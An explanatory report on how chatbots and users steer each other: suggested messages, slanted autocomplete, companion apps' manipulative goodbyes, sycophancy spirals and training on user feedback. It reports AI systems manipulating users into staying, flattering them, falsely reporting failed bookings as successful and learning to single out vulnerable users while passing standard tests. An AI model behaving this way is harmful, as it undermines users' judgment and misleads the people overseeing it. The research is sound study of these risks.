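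Suggested messages take four main forms:

- A clickable follow-up appears below an answer, and the user sends it by clicking.
- An autocomplete suggestion appears while the user is typing and predicts what comes next.
- A closing offer comes at the end of the model's reply, and the user can accept it by typing "yes".
- An assistant-initiated message arrives without any request. For example, the chatbot might write on the morning of the board meeting to offer a rehearsal.

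An offer at the end of a chatbot's reply clearly comes from the model. But when a user clicks a suggested follow-up or accepts an autocompleted message, they send words that a model wrote, and the chatbot may be unable to distinguish them from the user's own.

### Help with the empty prompt box

Teevan's point that people don't know what to type applies to later messages as well as the first. Su, Yang and Guo (2023), in *Prompt Your Mind*, had 14 people talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and rate the conversations. People who knew the subject wrote more detailed prompts and got more useful answers. People who didn't know it got brief explanations and found it hard to ask for more because they didn't know what to ask.

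Su and colleagues then built PromptMind, which shows three suggested messages after every answer. When one user asked where to find a good restaurant, the chatbot replied that it depended on the city and the user's tastes. PromptMind suggested "What are some popular restaurants in [city/area]?", which showed the user how to put the missing detail into a request.

In a test with 24 people, users of PromptMind found it more useful than ordinary ChatGPT-3.5 and reported less mental effort and frustration, although both systems used the same model. The test was small, PromptMind's developers ran it, and the benefits were self-reported.

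### Writing and choosing the suggestions

The simplest way to produce suggestions is a metaprompt. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on suggestions for online shopping, includes one for generating three clickable options of under 30 tokens each, written from the user's perspective. If the user's intention is unclear, the model guesses three probable questions. If the intention is clear but broad, the options narrow it, and if it is specific, they broaden it with related or alternative questions. Under these rules, the model always produces three options, even if the user has finished.

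Models aren't automatically good at writing the user's next message. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models do this and measured how often the message followed up on the answer just given. On standard test questions, Qwen3.5 models did so between 0.0% and 13.1% of the time, depending on the model's size and the test. Training on single questions and answers may train a model to produce a new question next, but this doesn't explain why models that share a conversation format differ so much. When models continued real conversations of several turns, the rate was 19% to 48% on two datasets.

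PromptMind uses a small model that Su and colleagues trained for the task. They started with conversations that people had rated above 85 out of 100, then used ChatGPT to write more like them. The model reads up to four previous exchanges before making suggestions. The system treats the suggestions that users select as good examples for later improvement.

A suggested question is no use if the chatbot can't answer it. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (2025) describes an assistant for visitors to Adobe's Summit conference that avoids this problem by preparing questions in advance. A model writes follow-up questions from an earlier question, its answer and the documents used to answer it. Human reviewers check that the follow-ups sound natural and that the system can answer them, and the assistant later shows users a selection.

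Larger services can learn from their own traffic. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a suggestion model trained on 15,000 examples from four weeks of a large assistant's logs, then improved by reinforcement learning on another 12,000. The researchers tested five systems on live users for a week, mainly by click-through rate, which measures how often users click on the suggestions. They also had people compare suggestions side by side for relevance, writing and new information:

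score = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

A system that won 50 of 100 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 20 would score 0.2. This check matters because the click-through rate covers only a single turn, so a click counts the same whether the answer helped or wasted the user's time.

### Clicks, time or finished work

Suppose the chatbot can show one suggestion after finishing the slide deck, and the company has tried three of them on 1,000 users each. The figures are invented:

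| Suggested message | Clicks | Extra minutes of use | Decks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which figures might the board question?" | 100 | 200 | 30 |
| "Show me five surprising facts about the company" | 300 | 900 | 6 |
| "Let's retell this as a story, slide by slide" | 150 | 3,000 | 9 |

A company that wanted clicks would choose the surprising facts, and one that wanted longer sessions would choose the story. Only a company that measured whether decks improved would choose the question about the board. None of these companies has to intend harm, because the ranking favors whatever the company measures.

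A company can count clicks on suggested messages within seconds, but it may never learn whether a suggestion helped the user with, say, a board meeting. It could ask users whether they finished what they came to do, but a system trained on their answers might learn to suggest only small, easy jobs that people are sure to complete. Some users would have typed the suggested message anyway, so the company should withhold suggestions from a random group and see whether those users do worse.

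### When suggested text changes the writer's opinion

Suggestions can affect users' views as well as what they click next. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people in the United States wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant whose suggestions either mostly favored social media or mostly criticized it.

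People whose assistant favored one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that side in a given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant's suggestions, so most were not just accepting whatever appeared. The effect was larger among people who rushed, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

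Opinions shifted too, though less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The average differences were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Among those whose views matched the assistant's, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

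Jakesch and colleagues did not ask people's opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not track how individuals changed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured these changes in two later experiments. Dolan (2026) reported on them for the news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Those who saw autocomplete suggestions favoring it ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words shifted.

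Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so new information alone doesn't explain the effect. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or the suggested arguments may have come to mind more easily afterwards, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking each of them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw slanted suggestions shifted their opinions toward the slant, while the control group's opinions did not change. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

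A small notice that suggestions may be biased is therefore unlikely to protect users. But these experiments used deliberately slanted suggestions for essays and measured opinions only in the short term. They don't show that a button labeled "Make it shorter" changes anyone's views. A suggested question with an opinion built in, such as "Why are standardized tests the fairest measure?", is closer to what they tested. A user who clicks on it asks for one side of the argument, perhaps without having chosen that side.

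### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and many earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% on the older chatbot Cleverbot, and did so more often after long conversations.

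The researchers tested six apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none. Some of the manipulative replies used more than one of these tactics:

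- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34.2% of manipulative replies);
- implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot (21.1%);
- pressing the user to answer a question (19.8%);
- hinting at something the user will miss (15.5%);
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13.4%);
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3.2%).

This audit shows what the apps do, but not why. A company may have trained its model to keep people talking, or the model may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. Character.ai advertises characters that its users create, so some of the possessive behavior there could come from a character's description.

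To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or with one of five tactics, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 other people read one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

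| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something missed | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Hurt feelings | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It kept people about six times as long as the neutral farewell, and it didn't make readers more likely to want to stop using the app. Complaints and cancellations might eventually discourage a company from using threats or guilt, but probably not from using this tactic.

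In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity after a 15-minute conversation from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57, so people who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. The hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which the person wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they were polite about it. One person who was trying to leave told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". A company that measured success by session length would count these messages as engagement. But the participants were paid and had only just met Jessie, so the experiment can't show how longtime users respond or whether the tactics bring anyone back the next day.

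### What companies promise

General-purpose chatbots have used a milder version of the same hint. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model meant to make conversations more fluid. Thirteen days later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, another update reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The notes don't include figures for how common such phrasing was before or after the update.

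OpenAI hasn't ruled out all closing offers. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a sample conversation in which a user requests the full text of a children's story. The approved reply declines and offers a summary or an analysis of the themes, "if you like?" This offer is useful because the user may not know what the chatbot can provide instead.

The same document forbids models from pursuing goals of their own, such as selling more of OpenAI's services. If a user with little money asks about upgrading, the approved reply points out that the free plan may be enough. The October 2025 version of this rule didn't mention time spent in the app, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment to optimize for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Under that wording, OpenAI decides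 which extra time is good for the user. OpenAI also notes that the *Model Spec* covers the model, not the whole product, so buttons that another part of the product generates may fall outside it.

OpenAI tested how well its models follow its Model Spec as a whole, using 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in the document, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84%. There is no separate figure for engagement or closing offers, and one would mean little with an average of fewer than three conversations per point. Grading one reply at a time also can't show whether a model keeps people talking longer than they want.

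Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds to their lives and not out of compulsion. Users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have mentioned wanting to improve. By this standard, Claude could offer to write speaker notes for a busy manager, but an offer to listen to a draft might better serve a manager who is practicing public speaking. The constitution sets out this aim but contains no measurements of how often Claude's offers meet it.

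The study of companion apps comes closer to a useful test of such promises, because it checks what a chatbot does when the user's wishes are clear. A company could run the same test on its own assistant by ending a few hundred conversations with "Thanks, that's all" and counting the replies that try to prolong the conversation.

### A test for a single suggestion

Three questions can help decide whether a particular suggestion is worth showing.

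A suggestion should serve the goal the user stated. Adding speaker notes to a slide deck serves that goal if the user has to present the deck, but probably doesn't if the user only wants to email it. If the user has already asked for something, such as checking that every figure is audited, the chatbot should do it rather than suggest it.

One test of a suggestion is whether the user would miss it if it were absent. An offer to adapt a slide deck for a shorter meeting could pass, since the user may not have known this was possible. A teaser such as "One of these figures could worry the board. Want to know which?" fails. The user would want the information, but it belongs in the answer, and the chatbot is withholding it to get another message.

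Declining a suggestion should be as easy as accepting it. Users can ignore a button below an answer, but many people feel they owe a response when the assistant's reply expresses hurt. Messages that the assistant initiates need a stricter standard because they interrupt the user. If someone ignores an offer to help them rehearse, the assistant shouldn't send another an hour later, and turning such messages off should take no more effort than answering one.

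A slant can still go unnoticed because each suggestion may look reasonable by itself. Most people in the writing experiments thought the suggestions were balanced, so a company can't rely on users to report a slant. It should collect a few hundred of its suggestions on a disputed subject, such as standardized testing, and count how many favor each side.

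## How a model and its user come to steer each other

A slanted suggestion can affect more than one message, because the user's next message may build on it. Suppose a sales manager is preparing a slide deck for the board and believes that a new supplier caused last year's fall in sales. The conversation might go like this:

1. The manager asks for a slide blaming the supplier.
2. The chatbot writes one that states the claim more firmly than the manager did and adds two points about late deliveries.
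3. The slide changes the manager's mind a little. The claim seems better founded, the late deliveries stand out, and dropping the supplier starts to look attractive.
4. The manager asks for another slide, recommending that the company drop the supplier.

The fourth step begins the next round. The chatbot's context now contains a bolder request and its own earlier slide, and its next reply depends on both. The user loop can also correct a mistake. If the chatbot had noted on the first slide that sales started falling before the supplier arrived, the manager might have asked about dates in the next prompt.

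### A toy model of the loop

Some simple arithmetic shows how small changes can add up. It is only an illustration, and the numbers don't come from any real chatbot. Let x be the strength of the user's leaning, such as how much the manager blames the supplier. The model answers with g times x, and the user moves a fraction w of the way toward that answer:

new x = x + w(gx − x) = x × (1 + w(g − 1))

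If g is 1.2, the chatbot overstates the user's view by a fifth. With w at 0.3, each turn multiplies the leaning by 1.06, so after 20 turns it is 3.2 times as strong. A chatbot with g at 0.9 would give a first reply that looks much the same, but it understates the view by a tenth. Each turn then multiplies the leaning by 0.97, so after 20 turns it has fallen to 0.54 of its starting strength.

The most important thing the toy model leaves out is outside evidence. Suppose the manager also checks the sales figures, which don't support the theory, and this reduces the leaning by a tenth of its current strength each turn. The multiplier drops from 1.06 to 0.96, and after 20 turns the leaning falls to 0.44 of its initial strength, even though the chatbot still exaggerates.

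The toy model also keeps g and w fixed, but real users may come to trust a chatbot more or less, and the model's answers can shift. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated political beliefs shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side.

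If g is exactly 1, the chatbot only repeats the user's view and nothing changes. That is probably too optimistic, because people may treat agreement as a new reason to believe something.

### When agreement counts as evidence

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly from the information available but doesn't know that the chatbot may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

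In one example, the user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, though they are in fact safe. Each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how likely the user thinks each view is. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the other way. If its reply is impartial, it reports one of the two facts at random. If its reply is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just gave, even if the claim is false.

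The user updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of this report if dangerous / chance if safe)

Each report of danger multiplies the user's odds on the false view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, the user becomes more than 99% sure of it once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12. Chandra and colleagues called this a catastrophic delusional spiral, and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy to see how often it happened.

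With an impartial chatbot, users almost never spiraled into believing the false view. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them did. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies caused significantly more spirals than the impartial one. A chatbot that made random claims, ignoring the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level. False claims therefore caused some of the spirals, but fitting the replies to the user's opinion caused more.

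Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing to danger, so when the chatbot can choose between two, at least one does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who voices a fear will therefore usually hear a true reason for it, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time.

Warning users about sycophancy also reduced the number of spirals, but spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, users noticed the pattern and discounted what the chatbot told them. For warned users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

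Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. But the simulated user gets every fact from the chatbot. Someone who reasons less well but also asks a doctor has evidence that the ideal reasoner lacked. The simulation shows that spirals can happen even when the user reasons well and the chatbot says nothing false, but it can't show how common they are among people with other sources.

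### Loops through memory and training

Saved memory can carry the loop into a new conversation. If the manager's assistant saves the note "the new supplier caused the fall in sales", a conversation next month may begin with that as a fact.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, which extract notes from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. The models deferred to users' mistaken beliefs more often with these systems than when they received the earlier conversations themselves. Extracting the notes substantially increased the effect, perhaps because a short note keeps the belief but drops the doubts the user expressed about it.

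Memory doesn't always make models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model is bad at building profiles. In GPT 5.1, information about the user did not increase sycophancy either.

A slower loop runs through training, where one user's reaction can affect the replies other people get. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy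 in check". The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger, so two of the longer loops, memory and training, were operating together.

The longest loop includes the training of future models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users and then learn them again from what those users write. The paper predicts that this will reduce the diversity of ideas and could make false beliefs hard to dislodge.

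### Is the human the only one steering?

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post by people who work closely with language models, proposed that AI safety researchers and models work together as "cyborgs". It held that in such a partnership "the human is the only one steering".

According to the post, an agent steers because its preferences keep pushing its thoughts in the same direction, and a base model, trained only to predict text, has no such preferences. It will continue any line of thought, and it won't make a worse prediction now to bring about some text later. So if the conversation as a whole has a direction, it must come from the human. The post's main example is Loom, a tool that displays many possible continuations as branches of a tree so the user can follow the good ones and prune the rest.

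One commenter was enthusiastic about the proposal but said the claim about steering was false unless qualified, because the model also helps set the direction by supplying the branches the person chooses between. Another commenter's basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Someone replied that failure might look less like a struggle for control and more like "an emergent goal structure" that neither the human nor the model started with.

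A third commenter described working so closely with a model that the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text disappeared. They warned that a model will continue negative thinking and that its characters can say hurtful things. Janus, who wrote the post's appendix about using GPT-3, was familiar with the experience and had designed interfaces to produce it. Janus replied that seeing many continuations at once made each one seem arbitrary and reduced its emotional effect, but admitted that text that felt true still affected them.

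Janus's story also supports the objection. While Janus was writing fiction with GPT-3, one branch produced an operating manual for an imaginary device called the Loom of Time. Janus's choices of continuations had made the manual possible, but Janus had not planned it, and it described an idea that Janus had not yet expressed. Janus later built the real Loom.

When someone in the thread warned against talking to a model for hours, the most useful reply was that the warning did not apply to base models, because their predictions had never affected their future inputs. A base model learns from text that already exists, so its predictions during training can't change what it sees next. When a model is trained on human approval, people react to its replies, and training strengthens whatever produced the reaction. The participant who defended base models conceded that two of the post's own proposals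 involved optimizing for human feedback. Most chatbots now have some training of this kind, so the argument applies to few everyday conversations.

Even for base models, the distinction shows only whether training rewarded the model for affecting people. A base model that continues a despairing passage with more despair can still affect the person reading it. In the toy model, g can be above 1 even if the language model has no goal.

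### When training rewards a model for changing its user

David Krueger, who started one of those comment threads, had already studied how such rewards arise. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a news site's recommendation system that scores well when it predicts what readers will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its readers to make them easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift".

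They call an incentive present if the behavior would raise the score, and hidden if the learner acts as though it weren't there. A small change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. Their simplest demonstration is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
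| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues trained agents on a game in which defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. They trained the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained a population of agents and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate had left themselves in a better position, so they scored higher and spread. In large populations the agents often cooperated, even though the reward was the same. Cooperation here represents a learner giving up some reward now to change its future inputs, which may be undesirable.

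They also simulated a news recommender. The outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulated readers always became more interested in whatever appeared at the top, so we can't learn from the experiment how easily real readers change. Moving the learners between separate environments, so that they didn't benefit from their own changes, mostly fixed the problem in the dilemma but not in the recommender.

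A company could create an outer loop like this by accident if it trained each version of a chatbot on single replies but kept the version whose users came back most often the following month. If one version happened to make people more dependent, the company would tend to keep it, even if no single reply had been rewarded for creating dependence.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when changing a person pays off. In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions at the time, showing conspiracy theories pays from the third step on:

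−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that looks only one step ahead wouldn't start gradually changing its users to make them easier to satisfy. It would still use clickbait, which gets an immediate reaction and loses readers' trust only later. Looking further ahead can therefore remove one harmful incentive and create another. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon regret, but it could reward gradually changing people so that they are easier to satisfy.

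Training on human ratings has a related weakness. People rate a reply after reading it, so a persuasive reply can influence the rating. Carroll and colleagues argue that such training can reward flattery, a false air of authority or leaving out inconvenient information.

### What happened when researchers trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested these incentives on simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other models played the users and gave each conversation a positive or negative rating. The researchers trained the model on the especially good and bad conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process. They used 128,000 starting situations of four kinds:

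- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
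- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

In most of these cases, the model exploits what users already want or can't see. The advice conversations come closest to rewarding the model for changing its user. Simulated users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model scored better when it persuaded them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

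They then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The prompt GEPA found had the same split between trusting and skeptical users, but here training put it in the model's weights, where nobody could read it. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

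The obvious remedies were unreliable. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even at up to 75% of the training data, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up bad weather at the destination. Harmful behavior also increased in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

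These results depend on simulated users designed to reward harm. The results show that training can find a vulnerable minority, but they don't measure how many real people are vulnerable. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studied models competing for the approval of simulated audiences, adds that real people can check outside sources and punish invented information.

Meta has tested this kind of training with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would get a heart, or "Love", reaction. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards, along with helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each:

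| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase meant about 280 more hearts per million messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. It also started ending conversations unnecessarily, because people tend to send a heart when they say goodbye. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

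The companion apps that pressed users to stay had the opposite fault, so training on user feedback doesn't always lead to longer conversations. Such training reinforces whatever tends to come before the chosen signal. Han and colleagues suggest retention (whether users keep coming back) and trust as signals for future work, but either could favor slower kinds of influence that a heart doesn't measure. We can't tell from their experiment whether the cheerful versions changed what users believed or wanted.

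Other evidence suggests that ordinary training doesn't necessarily push models toward taking over people's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such models score replies during training. The researchers generated several replies to each message and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change how often the chosen reply was potentially disempowering, for example by giving a direct verdict when a user had handed over a value judgment. This is reassuring, but it also means the preference model did little to correct the problem.

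The pressure toward short-term approval remains. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that current methods still rely heavily on ratings and comparisons of single replies, and *Position* (2026) argues that usage-based pricing and retention goals add to the pressure. Both papers argue for changing how developers train models, and neither reports an experiment showing how much users have changed.

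### Influence, manipulation and help

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if it changes how their preferences, beliefs or emotions develop, compared with what would have happened without the system. This definition covers good teachers as well as con artists, so avoiding all influence would be a poor goal. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

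Manipulation usually means influence that gets around a person's judgment, for instance by hiding an important fact or exploiting a fear. Help that the user would endorse can change them just as much, but they would still accept the change if they knew how it came about.

An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how hard these can be to separate. Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would break a rule she made because she expected this moment. The assistant could remind her of the rule and her reasons, then let her decide. That may be the best compromise, but it still favors her current wishes.

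Now suppose the assistant had learned in training that Alice was more satisfied when it soothed her worries than when it encouraged her to eat well. After months of this, she eats fast food without guilt and is glad of the change. The assistant manipulated her if it played down a real danger, even though she approves, but it helped her if it passed on test results showing that the danger had gone. Alice might give the same thumbs-up in both cases, so training on her ratings can't distinguish them.

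Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for whose preferences a system should serve, and found problems with all of them. Serving the original Alice could trap her in goals she has good reason to abandon, and serving the final Alice allows any influence that leaves her satisfied. Their most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing:

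value of acting, judged by θ ≥ value of doing nothing, judged by θ, for every θ

Here θ stands for one possible version of the person, with its own preferences and beliefs. The original Alice would object to the soothing, so the rule forbids it. But when the versions disagree strongly, the rule may permit only inaction.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests two caps on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, one for a single step and one for the total over a period. The second cap matters for the user loop because, in the toy model, a 6% increase per turn might stay under the first cap every time and still exceed the second after 20 turns.

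These caps limit the size of a change but not how the system causes it. Alice's test results could change her mind in a minute and exceed the single-step cap, while a little false reassurance each week might stay within both caps. The method therefore needs checking too. Alice could look at what the assistant left out, ask her doctor the same question, and see whether she still agrees with her new view.

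## What studies of users show about the loop

Studies of real people have mostly measured one part of the user loop at a time, though researchers can simulate the whole loop. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different AI systems, because the groups should otherwise be alike.

### Picking up a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and the network chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

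The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces were little help in predicting someone's answer, "more sad" was a slightly better guess, so the network favored it. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point tilt toward sad, and its answers kept the same 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it classified every set as more sad.

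Next, 50 new people did the task with the network as a partner. In each of 300 rounds they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. On their own, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last of six blocks with the network, they called 61.4% sad in their first answers, before seeing the network's. They had learned the bias and were applying it to faces they had not yet seen the network judge.

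Glickman and Sharot repeated this with human partners, and also misled some people about which kind of partner they had:

| Actual partner | Described as | Rise in "more sad" first answers, in points | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| Person | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| Person | Person | 0.9 | 11% |

The 0.9-point rise could be due to chance. The human partners had studied the first group's answers, much as the network had, but called only 55% of the sets sad, so there was less bias to pick up from them. People were also far more willing to change an answer when the partner who disagreed was described as an AI, whether or not that partner was one.

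An accurate AI can make people's own judgments more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. A program that overstated the share by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, while a program that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two programs influenced people equally relative to where people started, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

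A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot requested pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Participants had to choose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterward. People who saw abstract patterns instead did not change in this way.

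None of these partners was a chatbot, and Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long the bias lasted. Their face experiment shows a bias passing from people to a model and growing, and then passing to other people. They did not complete the loop by retraining the network on the second group's more biased answers, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing over further rounds. Few people have convictions about the average mood of 12 faces, and they may give up a political opinion less easily.

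### When the chatbot gives way

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both sides of a conversation about such opinions. They recruited 266 people to discuss one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The chatbot began by taking the opposite side from the person, and they argued for at least ten minutes. A comparison group only read a fixed statement. For one group of chatbot users, the system prompt included personal details such as age, occupation and initial opinion. The researchers then measured how far each side had moved on a five-point scale:

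| Group | Person's average movement | Chatbot's average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The people who talked to a chatbot did not change their positions significantly more than those who read a statement. The chatbot's position changed much more than theirs, usually toward the person's, and ended up near neutral on average. People noticed that the gap had narrowed but, according to Jiang and colleagues, underestimated how much.

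Some of that movement may have been justified, since a good argument should have some effect. The chatbot had also been instructed to take its starting position, so it may partly have drifted back to its usual middle ground. But two people on opposite sides of the same topic could both have seen it move toward their view. If both took this as a sign that they were right, at least one of them would be misled.

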